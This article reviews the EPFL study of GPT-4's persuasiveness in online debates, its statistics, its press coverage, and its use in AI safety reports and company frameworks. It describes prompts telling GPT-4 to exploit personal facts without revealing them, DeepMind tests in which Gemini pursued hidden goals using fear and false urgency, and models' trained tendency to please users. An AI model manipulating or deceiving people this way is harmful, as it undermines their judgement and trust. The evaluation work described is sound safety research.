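# How EPFL's GPT-4 persuasion study was received in debates about AI risk and manipulation

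## What did the study test, and what do its numbers mean?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports a randomised experiment on how well a chatbot can change people's minds in a debate. Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West ran it at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, with co-author Riccardo Gallotti of Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, Italy. Participants in the United States argued in writing for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI large language model. In some debates, the opponent received a few facts about the participant. GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive than human opponents, and people writing about elections, targeted advertising and AI risk soon cited the result.

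Most earlier experiments had shown people a single text, written by a model or by a person, and measured their opinions afterwards. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, noted that researchers still knew little about live conversation and that tests of tailored messages had given conflicting results. Their preprint, released in March 2024, covered 560 debates and 820 people, with 40 debates still to come in one condition. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the full results, from 600 debates and 900 people, in May 2025. The main estimate barely changed, from 81.7% higher odds of agreeing with the opponent to 81.2%. The published abstract added a second figure, 64.4%, which comes from the same result.

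Persuasion, in this debate, means changing someone's belief or opinion by communicating with them, honestly or not. (Some researchers, such as Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, define it as a deliberate attempt to influence beliefs, attitudes or intentions, whether or not the attempt succeeds.) Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The experiment measured persuasion and had no test for manipulation, so an honest argument and a manipulative one would have scored the same if they changed the reader's opinion equally. Personalisation, or microtargeting, means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient.

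### One debate from start to finish

Between December 2023 and February 2024, Salvi and colleagues recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person debated once and was paid £2.50. Participants first completed a survey on their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the software randomly assigned an opponent, a topic and a side to each person who had finished the survey. For example, someone could be assigned to argue yes on "Should the Penny Stay in Circulation?" regardless of their own opinion.

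Before learning which side they would argue, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent's opening and three to write a conclusion. This is a simplified version of the format used in competitive academic debating. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent had been a human or an AI, before the researchers told them the answer.

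To score persuasion, Salvi and colleagues reversed the ratings where necessary so that a higher number always means closer to the opponent's position. For someone arguing yes, a rating of *A* becomes 6 − *A*. If someone arguing to keep the penny moves from 4 to 3, their score therefore rises from 2 to 3, one point towards the opponent.

Paid annotators rated a pool of 60 topics, and the researchers cut it to 30 by dropping first the topics on which opinion was most one-sided and then those that looked hardest to debate. They sorted the 30 into three groups of ten by "strength", meaning how far the annotators' ratings lay from neutral on average. These labels are not very reliable. Abortion and the death penalty were in the low-strength group and school uniforms in the high-strength one, and in the preprint the grouping correlated very poorly with how strongly the participants themselves felt.

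### The conditions

Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, and the opponent either saw the participant's six survey answers or did not. That makes four conditions of 150 debates each. Counting the three topic groups gives the published version's 2 × 2 × 3 design, with 50 debates in each of its 12 cells. The researchers compared the other three conditions with a human baseline, debates in which two people argued without seeing each other's answers. Both people's ratings count in the baseline debates, but when one person saw the other's answers, only the ratings of the person who saw none are used. The 900 participants therefore yield 750 measured outcomes.

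At each stage GPT-4 received a short prompt with its side, whatever the opponent had just written, and a limit of one or two sentences. In the personalised condition the prompt also listed the six facts about the opponent and marked political orientation as important. It instructed the model to "astutely use this information" to write arguments more likely to convince that opponent, without mentioning the facts or revealing that it had them.

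The plain prompt contains only a request for a concise argument. The prompt with personal facts also includes an explicit request to persuade, so a difference between the two GPT-4 conditions could come from the facts, the request to persuade, or both.

### The results

The table shows how much the odds of agreeing more with the opponent after the debate changed, relative to the human baseline. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, roughly the values that fit the data reasonably well. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if P is below 0.05.

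| Opponent | Preprint, 820 people | Published version, 900 people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.7% (+26.3 to +161.4), P < 0.01 | +81.2% (+26.0 to +160.7), P < 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.3% (−16.7 to +76.6), P = 0.31 | +21.9%, P = 0.30 |
| Person with personal facts | −17.4% (−46.1 to +26.5), P = 0.38 | −15.7%, P = 0.38 |

Only personalised GPT-4 differs clearly from the baseline, and its interval is wide. The true increase in the odds could be about a quarter, or enough to more than double them. The preprint's interval for plain GPT-4 runs from somewhat less persuasive than people to nearly as persuasive as the estimate for the personalised version, so P = 0.30 does not prove that plain GPT-4 and people are equally persuasive. The result is also inconclusive for humans with personal facts, who may have done slightly worse or slightly better than humans without them.

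The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 is more relevant to microtargeting. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the odds were about 50% higher with the personal facts (and the request that came with them) than without. That difference has P = 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that personalised GPT-4 is more persuasive than people is much stronger than the evidence that personalisation is the reason.

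On the high-strength topics alone, the estimate for personalised GPT-4 was +64.2% (P = 0.14), which is weak evidence in either direction. These topics covered only a third of the debates, so the estimate is noisier than the one for all debates and does not show that strong opinions protect people. The doubtful labels also make it harder to interpret. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues also found Republicans easier to persuade than Democrats (+60%, interval +6 to +141, P = 0.02), but they estimated 25 demographic effects at once, and one result like that would not be surprising by chance.

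The experiment is small for its field. Hölbling and colleagues include it in their pooled analysis as two comparisons of 300 people each, alongside three comparisons of roughly 4,000 each. They highlight it as a small study with a notably high effect, and they think the effect was probably high because the study used personalisation.

### What 81.2% and 64.4% mean

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, and "+81.2%" means an odds ratio of 1.812. Here the outcome is a final rating above a given point on the five-point scale, and the comparison is between people who started with the same opinion. The statistical model assumes that debating personalised GPT-4 multiplies the odds by the same factor whichever point is chosen.

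Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of people who debate another person end up above the line. Their odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 0.78, which is a chance of 0.78 / 1.78, or about 44%. That is a rise of 14 percentage points, or a little under a half in relative terms. "81% more likely to agree" is therefore wrong, and it would be further off if the starting chance were higher.

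The 64.4% is the same odds ratio in another form: 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644. To see why, take two people with the same starting opinion, one who debated personalised GPT-4 and one who debated a person. On the illustrative numbers:

- Only the person who debated GPT-4 ends up above the line in 0.437 × 0.70 = 30.6% of such pairs.
- Only the person who debated a human does in 0.30 × 0.563 = 16.9%.
- In the remaining 52.5% they finish on the same side of it.

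Leave out the ties, and GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 30.6 / 47.5 = 64.4% of the pairs that are left. Any other starting chance gives the same share, though a different number of ties. (This is exact for one line at a time and approximate for the five-point scale as a whole.)

The 64.4% figure covers only cases with "a clear difference in persuasive effectiveness" between GPT-4 and human opponents, as Gallotti correctly said in FBK's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) now more persuasive than humans in debates?* (2025). It is not the share of debates that GPT-4 won or the share of people whose minds it changed. No participant debated both opponents, and chance alone would give 50%.

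In a simpler linear model, which treats the ratings as ordinary numbers, personalised GPT-4 has an advantage of 0.36 points over the human baseline. That is about a third of one step on the scale, or 9% of the distance from one end to the other.

### Opinions that hardened

According to the preprint, personalised GPT-4 moved the average participant 0.14 points towards its side, while in debates between two people the average participant moved 0.22 points away from the opponent. The average was negative in every condition except personalised GPT-4. The 0.36-point advantage is the difference between +0.14 and −0.22, so about three-fifths of it comes from human debaters failing to persuade.

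Salvi and colleagues suspect the format is partly responsible. Participants wrote their own case before they read their opponent's, and may have persuaded themselves. If so, they drifted towards the side the software had assigned them, which may not have been the side they favoured beforehand.

People who faced GPT-4 had also written their own arguments first, so the model presumably met the same resistance, and the 0.36 is still a valid comparison between GPT-4 and human opponents. The 0.14 figure measures how far GPT-4 can move someone from their starting position. With 150 people and a standard deviation of 1.18 in the preprint's ratings, its standard error is about 0.10, too large to rule out an average shift of zero. The hardening in the human debates is better supported, at roughly three standard errors from zero.

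### How GPT-4 argued

If the personal facts helped, their effect might be visible in the text. The researchers ran the debates through LIWC, a program that counts words by psychological and linguistic category, and through a classifier for social signals such as trust and humour. GPT-4 wrote more analytically than people and drew more on factual knowledge. People used "I" and "you" more, wrote longer and more readable texts, and appealed more to similarity, support and fun. Some of these differences follow from the prompts, which limited GPT-4 to a sentence or two and discouraged it from addressing the opponent directly.

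GPT-4's style, however, hardly differed with or without personal facts. The researchers suspect that personalisation affected which arguments the model used, not how it worded them. That would fit the numbers, but it cannot be tested by counting words.

A later reanalysis makes it less likely that the analytical style persuaded people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used a newer language model to score the persuaders' messages in all 750 outcomes for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion (P = 0.031), while appeals to logic and emotion showed no clear link. They found the same pattern in 32 new debates they ran with GPT-5 as the persuader. Because nobody varied the appeals at random, these correlations cannot show that removing appeals to authority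 would have made the messages more persuasive.

Participants often recognized GPT-4 by its style. About three in four of those who debated it said afterwards, correctly, that their opponent was an AI, while those who had debated a human guessed no better than chance. Participants who thought they were debating an AI also tended to agree with their opponent more. FBK reports that the researchers could not tell whether this belief made people more likely to agree, or whether people changed their minds first and then decided that only an AI could have persuaded them.

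## How did the press and the authors present the result?

Reporters covered the study twice, as a preprint in spring 2024 and as a journal article from 19 May 2025. Several of their mistakes came from press releases. The widely repeated claim that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive relied on a comparison that the researchers miscalculated and did not correct until September 2026.

### Spring 2024

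The first wave of coverage included EPFL's press release *AI's new power of persuasion*, in which Robert West brought up Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that used data from millions of Facebook profiles in political campaigns. West argued that a language model connected to Facebook likes can fit its messages to the information it has about each person: "This is Cambridge Analytica on steroids." In the experiment, GPT-4 had six survey answers and no Facebook data, so the comparison is West's extrapolation. West also predicted that people would use language models "to try to swing the election" in the United States that year. He did not predict that they would succeed, and the experiment could not have supported such a prediction because it measured opinions minutes after a debate and did not measure votes.

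EPFL correctly reported the main figure as 81.7% higher odds, but it was less careful about GPT-4 without personal data, writing that the model "still outperformed humans, but the effect was far lower". Salvi and colleagues had used almost the same words in the preprint's abstract, but added that the difference was not statistically significant, which EPFL left out. The preprint was inconsistent on this point. In its discussion section, the researchers wrote that language models "significantly outperform human participants across every topic and demographic", which their result for GPT-4 without personal data does not support.

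New Scientist's headline and summary, as reposted in Lifeboat's *AI chatbots beat humans at persuading their opponents in debates*, did not mention the personal data. In early April, New Atlas published *GPT-4 is 82% more persuasive than humans*, whose headline presented an increase in odds as an increase in persuasiveness. The article itself was better in places, describing the 21% edge of GPT-4 without personal data as statistically insignificant and mentioning that debates between people tended to harden opinions. But it treated the worse performance of people given personal data as a real finding, although that result was inconclusive, and it predicted that AI would soon be "the greatest manipulator of opinion that the world has ever seen". One commenter confused the size of an effect with its P-value, objecting that anything above 5% is statistically significant, so 21% must be "a game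 changer".

The Decoder's *A personalized chatbot is more likely to change your mind* also reported that plain GPT-4's advantage was not significant, and it included the study's main limitations. But it wrongly stated that personalised GPT-4 increased participants' agreement by 81.7%. The actual advantage over human opponents was about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

By 15 April the story had reached a monitor of AI incidents and hazards on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The entry, OECD's *AI Language Models Proven More Persuasive Than Humans in Online Debates* (2024), has an AI-generated summary in which language models are "significantly more persuasive" than people and "especially" so with personal data. The non-significant result had become a significant one. The full title also refers to "manipulation risks", although the experiment did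 not test for manipulation. (The website warns that such entries do not represent the OECD's official views.)

### May 2025

The 64.4% figure in the abstract of *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* applies only to pairs in which the AI and the human were not equally persuasive. Springer Nature, the journal's publisher, left out that condition in its press release, which appears in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*. It also gave the figure in two incompatible forms, first describing GPT-4 as more persuasive than humans "64% of the time" and two paragraphs later as "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents".

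The second version makes no sense. It implies that GPT-4 produced 1.644 times as much persuasion as people did, but in the preprint's data, people who debated another person moved away from their opponent's position on average, so there is no positive amount to multiply. A commenter made a similar objection on Slashdot, under *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*, a post that quotes Nature's news story. Under the heading "64.4% more than zero?", the commenter argued that online debates hardly persuade anybody and that the statistic might not mean anything.

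Davis (2025), the Guardian's science correspondent, reported the study in *AI can be more persuasive than humans in debates, study finds*. A TrendingPulseNews blog post, *AI can be more persuasive than humans in debates, scientists find* (2025), reproduces that report at length. Technology sites followed, including Gizmodo with *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* and eWeek with Ticong's (2025) *‘Fascinating and Terrifying’*. Reason followed too, with *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*, as did the psychology news site PsyPost in July, with an interview by Dolan (2025) in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*. The table compares their accounts.

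| Outlet | GPT-4 with personal data | GPT-4 without it |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian, via TrendingPulseNews | Shifted views more 64% of the time, where the two were not equally persuasive | Similar to people |
| Nature's news story, via Slashdot | 64.4% more persuasive; also out-argued people 64% of the time | About the same as people |
| Gizmodo | 64.4% more persuasive; odds of changing a mind up 81.2% | Indistinguishable from people |
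| Ticong, eWeek | Won 64% of debates; won 64.4% of those with clear results; 81% more likely to shift opinions | No clear comparison with people |
| Reason | More persuasive about 64% of the time | About the same as people |
| Dolan, PsyPost | Did better in 64.4% of debates where the two were not equally persuasive; also, quoting Salvi, more persuasive about 64% of the time; odds up 81% | Not significantly better than people |

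Only the Guardian kept the condition about ties throughout. PsyPost stated it once but also quoted Salvi's "about 64% of the time" without it. Ticong's eWeek article treats odds as probability in the phrase "81% more likely". It also has a garbled sentence in which "non-personalized AI" benefits little from personal data, which it did not have. The article opens with researchers calling the 64% result "both fascinating and terrifying", but in Nature's story only Salvi said this, and he was describing the prospect that people would start using language models once they saw how well they persuade.

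Most of these outlets reported that GPT-4 had no clear advantage without personal data. Gizmodo undercut the point by opening with the claim that GPT-4 "reliably wins debates" and gets "even more persuasive" when it has the data. The phrase "about the same" is also a little too strong for an inconclusive result. New Atlas and The Decoder gave readers more information by printing the 2024 estimate for plain GPT-4 and adding that it was not significant.

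In FBK's release, Gallotti said that GPT-4 did better than people "even when provided with only minimal personal information". A hasty reader could take that to include no information at all, but Gallotti did not claim that GPT-4 won without personal data. That claim appears, unqualified, in EPFL's 2024 release, which shortened a sentence from the preprint.

### Did the personal data make the difference?

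The Guardian reported that personal information made the AI more persuasive, and Dolan wrote that GPT-4 with such information was "significantly more persuasive than any other opponent". Both accounts matched the paper, which gave P = 0.04 for the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reran the analysis and corrected the P value to 0.07, above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The odds were 48.7% higher with personal data, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%.

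The researchers withdrew their statement that personalised GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the plain version. They now advise caution in attributing its persuasiveness to personalisation alone rather than to GPT-4's general ability to persuade. The estimate has barely changed, and P = 0.04 was already weak evidence, so a careful reader of the original paper has little to revise. The researchers still maintain that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. This requires GPT-4 to have gained more from the six facts than people did, and neither gain is statistically significant by itself.

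Dolan also reasoned that GPT-4 must have been "uniquely good at using personal traits", because it clearly beat people with the data and did not clearly beat them without it. This does not follow, even on the original figures, because one result can be statistically significant and another not without the two differing reliably. On the corrected figures, these two results do not differ reliably.

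To explain the supposed gap between GPT-4 and people, Salvi told PsyPost that most people don't know how to tailor arguments on the fly, while the AI seemed to do it "almost effortlessly". West's explanation was that AI models are "almost every human on the internet put together". A simpler possible explanation, mentioned in the preprint, is time pressure, since people given personal data had to read and apply it within the same few minutes as everyone else.

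There is some evidence that GPT-4 did use the data. Salvi said that in debates on universal basic income, it presented the policy to Republicans as a source of economic growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. Reason described a similar pair of debates. These examples show that the model changed its arguments to suit the reader, but not that doing so persuaded more people.

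### "Already a reality"

Salvi made his strongest claims in the PsyPost interview, where he said that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality" and called winning about 64% of the time "a landslide". The paper's claims are more modest. Gizmodo quotes the paper's description of the experiment as a "proof of concept" for what could happen on platforms such as Reddit, Facebook or X.

The 64% leaves out ties, so it isn't a share of all the votes, as "landslide" suggests. It is also uncertain, since the published interval for the odds, converted in the same way as the main estimate, runs from about 56% to 72%. The comparison behind "superhuman" was with paid online participants, not skilled persuaders. Salvi and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that people might argue less well for an assigned position they don't hold. They found no significant effect of this kind in the debates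 between two people (P = 0.18), and the estimate pointed the other way. This check could not show how GPT-4 would do against practised debaters.

Salvi was more cautious about real online arguments and told PsyPost that whether the AI could hold its own there was "still an open question". On elections, the press gave more space to the warnings than to the caveats. The Guardian quoted Salvi on "armies of bots microtargeting undecided voters" and reported that Salvi thought malicious actors had probably started using such tools already. PsyPost printed the same line about bots in July, along with the caveat that at least 76 countries had held elections in 2024 and there was no evidence so far that AI had played a significant role in them. Salvi added that such influence is hard to trace, so the lack of evidence is only partly reassuring. Well over a year later, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*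 (Tadepalli, 2026) still found no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies.

Salvi also hoped that persuasive AI could weaken conspiracy beliefs, reduce hostility between political parties, and encourage people to exercise or eat less meat. Gallotti called on online platforms to adopt safeguards and suggested answering disinformation campaigns with personalised counter-arguments from the same kind of model, which FBK was developing in its AI4TRUST project.

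### Outside experts

Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge, told the Guardian that the study reopened discussion of "potential mass manipulation of public opinion" through personalised conversations. But he also noted that some research, including his own, had attributed the persuasiveness of language models to reasoning and evidence, and that one study had found no gain from personal information. The corrected result is compatible with that view. Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford, worried more about misuse, such as terrorist groups radicalising teenagers, and wanted lawmakers to act before it happened. He also saw positive uses, for example in health chatbots.

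Three academics commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), and two of them disagreed about how widely the result applies. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School thought the mechanisms would extend to countries such as Spain, which also has high exposure to AI-generated content and growing polarisation. He said the study confirmed "with solid data" that the technology can manipulate, misinform or polarise on a large scale, and suggested considering controls on algorithmic persuasion like those on targeted advertising. David Losada, a computer scientist at the Spanish research centre CiTIUS, stressed the restricted setting and the biased sample, mostly Americans who regularly use one research platform. He wanted tests in other languages and regions before anyone assumed the result applied elsewhere. Losada's reading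 is safer, since the experiment included nobody outside the United States and did not measure misinformation or polarisation.

Losada also doubted that a real persuader could easily find out someone's ethnicity or political affiliation. The researchers expected this to be easy, and cited studies in which software inferred personal attributes from Facebook likes and Reddit posts. Salvi told the Guardian that richer data from social media might make the effect stronger. The experiment did not test whether such details are easy to obtain, because participants supplied their own. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia proposed a test closer to ordinary use, in which the chatbot gathers information about the user during the conversation. Curto welcomed the public release of the code and data, and wanted researchers to repeat the study with models from Meta, Anthropic and Alibaba.

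## How have AI safety reports and company risk documents used the study?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) reviews research on AI risks for the governments that met at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the group of 96 experts who produced it. The section on manipulation of public opinion cites the EPFL preprint for the findings that people in debates were "just as likely to agree with AI opponents" as with human ones, and that the AI was more likely to persuade them if it had personal information of the kind found on social media accounts.

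"Just as likely" is too strong, because the preprint's result for GPT-4 without personal data was inconclusive. The claim about personal information most naturally reads as a comparison between the two versions of GPT-4. That comparison lost statistical significance in the researchers' correction, twenty months after Bengio's report came out. The report doesn't clearly mention the study's best-supported result, that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people.

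In the surrounding text, Bengio limited the claim that AI content can match human persuasion to "experimental settings" and wrote that there was no scientific consensus on how much AI would help campaigns to manipulate the public. In a review of 99 studies of fake news, only eight had tried to measure its direct impact.

### The 2026 edition

In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite the published paper (reference 378) in their section on influence and manipulation. They use it, along with seven other works, to support a single statement, that AI systems are "as or more convincing than non-expert humans". This use suits the study much better. The human debaters were paid online participants, so "non-expert" is accurate. The correction does not affect the statement, which does not depend on whether the personal data made the difference.

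Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on personalisation mixed. Some experiments found that it added about 3 percentage points to a message's effect, while others found small effects or none. They cite other work and leave out the EPFL study without giving a reason. Including it would hardly have changed their conclusion, since its corrected estimate for adding personal data is inconclusive. The EPFL study also found a 0.36-point advantage (9% of the scale) for personalised GPT-4 over human debaters. That figure is not comparable with the 3 percentage points, which are the gain from personalised messages over generic ones from the same kind of source.

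The study is also missing from the edition's table of representative experiments. Size cannot be the reason, because the seven experiments in the table range from 108 participants to 76,977. Most of them have effects in percentage points, which the EPFL paper did not use for its main result, but that is only a guess at the explanation. For a live comparison between AI and human persuaders, the table has a later experiment with 1,242 people, which Salvi co-wrote with Philipp Schoenegger and others. After talking to an AI, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions changed by 17 points, against 9 after talking to another person. (Horta Ribeiro was one of several dozen informal reviewers of the edition. So was Kobi Hackenburg, whose work the writers do cite on personalisation.)

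The table's caption describes the results as estimates of "model manipulation capabilities", but one row covers an experiment in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, which the writers call arguably beneficial. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and the section deliberately covers both. A reader who sees only the caption could still think that all seven experiments measured manipulation.

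### "Large-scale shifts"

The Shanghai AI Laboratory makes a much stronger claim. In the February 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote that AI systems bring about "large-scale shifts in public or agent attitudes on critical topics" through persuasion or manipulation. They cite the EPFL paper and a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues on personalised messages. The first version of the report, published in July 2025, contained the same sentence and citations.

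The EPFL study doesn't support this wording. Each of its 900 participants had one debate, and only 150 faced a GPT-4 that had their personal data. Those 150 moved towards GPT-4's side by an average of only 0.14 points, which is neither a shift in many people nor a large shift in a few. Some of the topics were critical, such as abortion, but others were school uniforms and the penny. The study didn't test whether GPT-4 could change the attitudes of AI agents.

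A more charitable reading is that Liu and colleagues may have meant that models *could* cause such shifts, since the sentence appears under the heading "Potential Risk". The study would then be evidence that a model can influence a person in a single conversation, and the rest would be extrapolation. A model can hold far more conversations than a person can, but the study collected no data on whether many brief conversations would add up to a lasting change in public attitudes.

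The report's definition is part of the problem. Liu and colleagues treat persuasion and manipulation as a single risk and write that a significant opinion shift "indicates successful persuasion and manipulation". By that standard, someone whose opinion shifts significantly because of a sound argument has been manipulated.

The laboratory also ran its own tests. In the first version, models tried to change people's opinions on nine controversial topics over several turns of conversation, and the more capable models generally did better. In the 2026 version's new tests, ten recent models each tried to reverse the attitude of another model playing a voter. They moved it in the intended direction in 82% to 99% of conversations, and in a simulated vote they succeeded 65% to 94% of the time.

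These rates are weak evidence of how easily people can be persuaded. Liu and colleagues attribute them to a "compliance-obedience bias" in the persuaded models, which they trace to training that rewards pleasing the user. The EPFL participants were far harder to persuade. The laboratory's proposed remedy, extra training, reduced the average opinion shift of one small model by 62%, but it doesn't protect the model's users from persuasion.

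Like risk reports, a research paper on how people respond to AI assistants has overstated the result. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes personalised GPT-4 as having an "81.7% higher chance" of increasing agreement, and treats this as evidence of the power of personalisation. The figure is an increase in odds, not probability. It also compares personalised GPT-4 with people, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had without the personal data.

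### A hazard, but not an incident

The machine-written summary in the OECD monitor's April 2024 entry overstated the result, but the entry's classification is more accurate. The monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The software labelled the entry a hazard because the news coverage "does not describe a realized harm". It listed violations of rights, harm to communities and disruption of democratic processes as possible harms.

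That label is reasonable, but it rests on the researchers' warnings about future misuse. The experiment did not measure any of these harms. Bengio and colleagues note that most evidence on harm from AI-generated fake content comes from incident databases, including the OECD's, because systematic measurements are lacking. Anyone who counts the entries in these databases without separating hazards from incidents would count this experiment as a case of AI harm.

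### Google DeepMind's tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation under its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that this level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. A model would not reach this level just by winning short debates against strangers, because the definition also requires a route to severe harm.

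Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind the tests in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, personal finance and health. Their design differs from EPFL's in almost every way.

| | EPFL study | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 in the United States | 10,101 in Britain, the United States and India |
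| Comparison | A debate with another person | Static cards arguing for one side |
| Personal data | Six facts, in some debates | No test of personalisation |
| Outcome | Agreement from 1 to 5 | Beliefs from 0 to 100, then actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus |
| Manipulative tactics | No measure | Counts of eight tactics, in the policy conversations |

Gemini had a hidden goal in every conversation, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition, its instructions were to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, the instructions omitted these tactics and prohibited deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation. Another language model then searched the policy conversations and found the tactics in 30.3% of Gemini's responses with the manipulative instructions and 8.8% without them.

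The extra manipulation made little difference. In the policy studies, both versions of Gemini changed beliefs more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly. The manipulative version did better on some measures in finance and health. In health, however, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while attacks on other groups were associated with more change in belief. These last results are only suggestive, because they are correlations and Akbulut and colleagues did not adjust them for the number of comparisons.

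If a model can change minds about as well with few manipulative tactics as with many, then a change of opinion like the one the EPFL study measured is poor evidence of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have contributed to it. Their results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, where 22 of 24 comparisons were significant. That supports David Losada's caution about applying the EPFL result outside the United States.

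The new study can't show whether Gemini is more persuasive than a person, because no human persuaders took part. It also can't separate the effect of Gemini's arguments from the effect of using a conversation instead of a set of cards. The stakes were low, too, because the charities, investment funds and food supplements were invented. King describes the method as a validated way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but the design supports only King's caveat, in the same paragraph, that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

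Akbulut and colleagues do not cite the EPFL study, but they cite the later experiment by Schoenegger, Salvi and others when comparing AI with human persuaders. On personalisation, they contrast Matz's positive results with the small effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found, and they leave highly personalised manipulation to future work. King's post does not mention the EPFL study either, so these sources give no basis for saying that the study led to DeepMind's new capability level or its tests.

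DeepMind was already using the method before the paper appeared. In November 2025 it published manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro in the model's public documentation, and King writes that the company bases its model testing on the same evaluations. DeepMind plans to extend them to audio, video and images, and to AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its own persuasion study in April 2024, within weeks of the EPFL preprint, though the timing does not show that either influenced the other. EPFL staged live debates, while Anthropic compared arguments written by its models with arguments written by people. Each generation of models was more persuasive than the last, and arguments by the most capable model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ statistically from the human ones in persuasiveness. Axios presented this lack of a statistical difference as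 equality in its headline, *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), much as Bengio's first edition did with plain GPT-4.

OpenAI, which made the model in the EPFL experiment, moved in the opposite direction from DeepMind. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), the company's plan for handling severe risks from new models, has three "tracked categories" of dangerous capability. Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version but is not in the second. It is also absent from the list of less developed "research categories", which includes long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance in tests.

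OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks. It said it would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models for this risk before release, though OpenAI said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are. OpenAI explained that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". This argument is about who should deal with the risk and does not depend on any particular estimate of how persuasive the models are.

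In the newsletter post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that tracking persuasion had been one of the best features of the original framework and that other laboratories' frameworks lacked it. (DeepMind added its manipulation level five months later.) Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with some kinds of persuasion, but argued that this did not address the upper levels in OpenAI's first framework. The second-highest level was roughly the skill of someone who can change opinion across a whole country. In his view, a company has to look for such abilities well before they arrive, because once they arrive it would be too late to prepare. The EPFL experiment does little to settle the dispute, since beating paid strangers in a ten-minute debate is far below the second-highest level and does not show how quickly models might reach it.

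## Do later experiments and real-world evidence bear the result out?

People have cited the EPFL study as evidence that AI is more persuasive than people, that personal data gives it the advantage, and that results from a ten-minute debate apply to elections and social media. Later experiments strongly support the first claim but give much less support to the one about personal data. Evidence from outside the laboratory so far mostly shows small effects.

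### AI against human persuaders

When the EPFL paper came out in May 2025, the research as a whole did not show that AI was more persuasive than people. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies up to 22 May and found seven that compared language models directly with people. They pooled 12 results, two of them from EPFL, covering 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.09, so the two were about equally persuasive.

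That average covers very different experiments. About three-quarters of the variation between the results reflects real differences rather than chance. Few of the studies resemble a live debate with GPT-4, since five of the 12 results come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and seven come from single written messages. In an analysis that accounted for model, format and subject together, AI did better relative to human persuaders in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this analysis may fit noise because it includes so few results.

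In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and its academic partners released a much larger comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, these participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to persuade by supplying information. The table gives effects in percentage points, compared with people who had chatted to an AI about a neutral topic.

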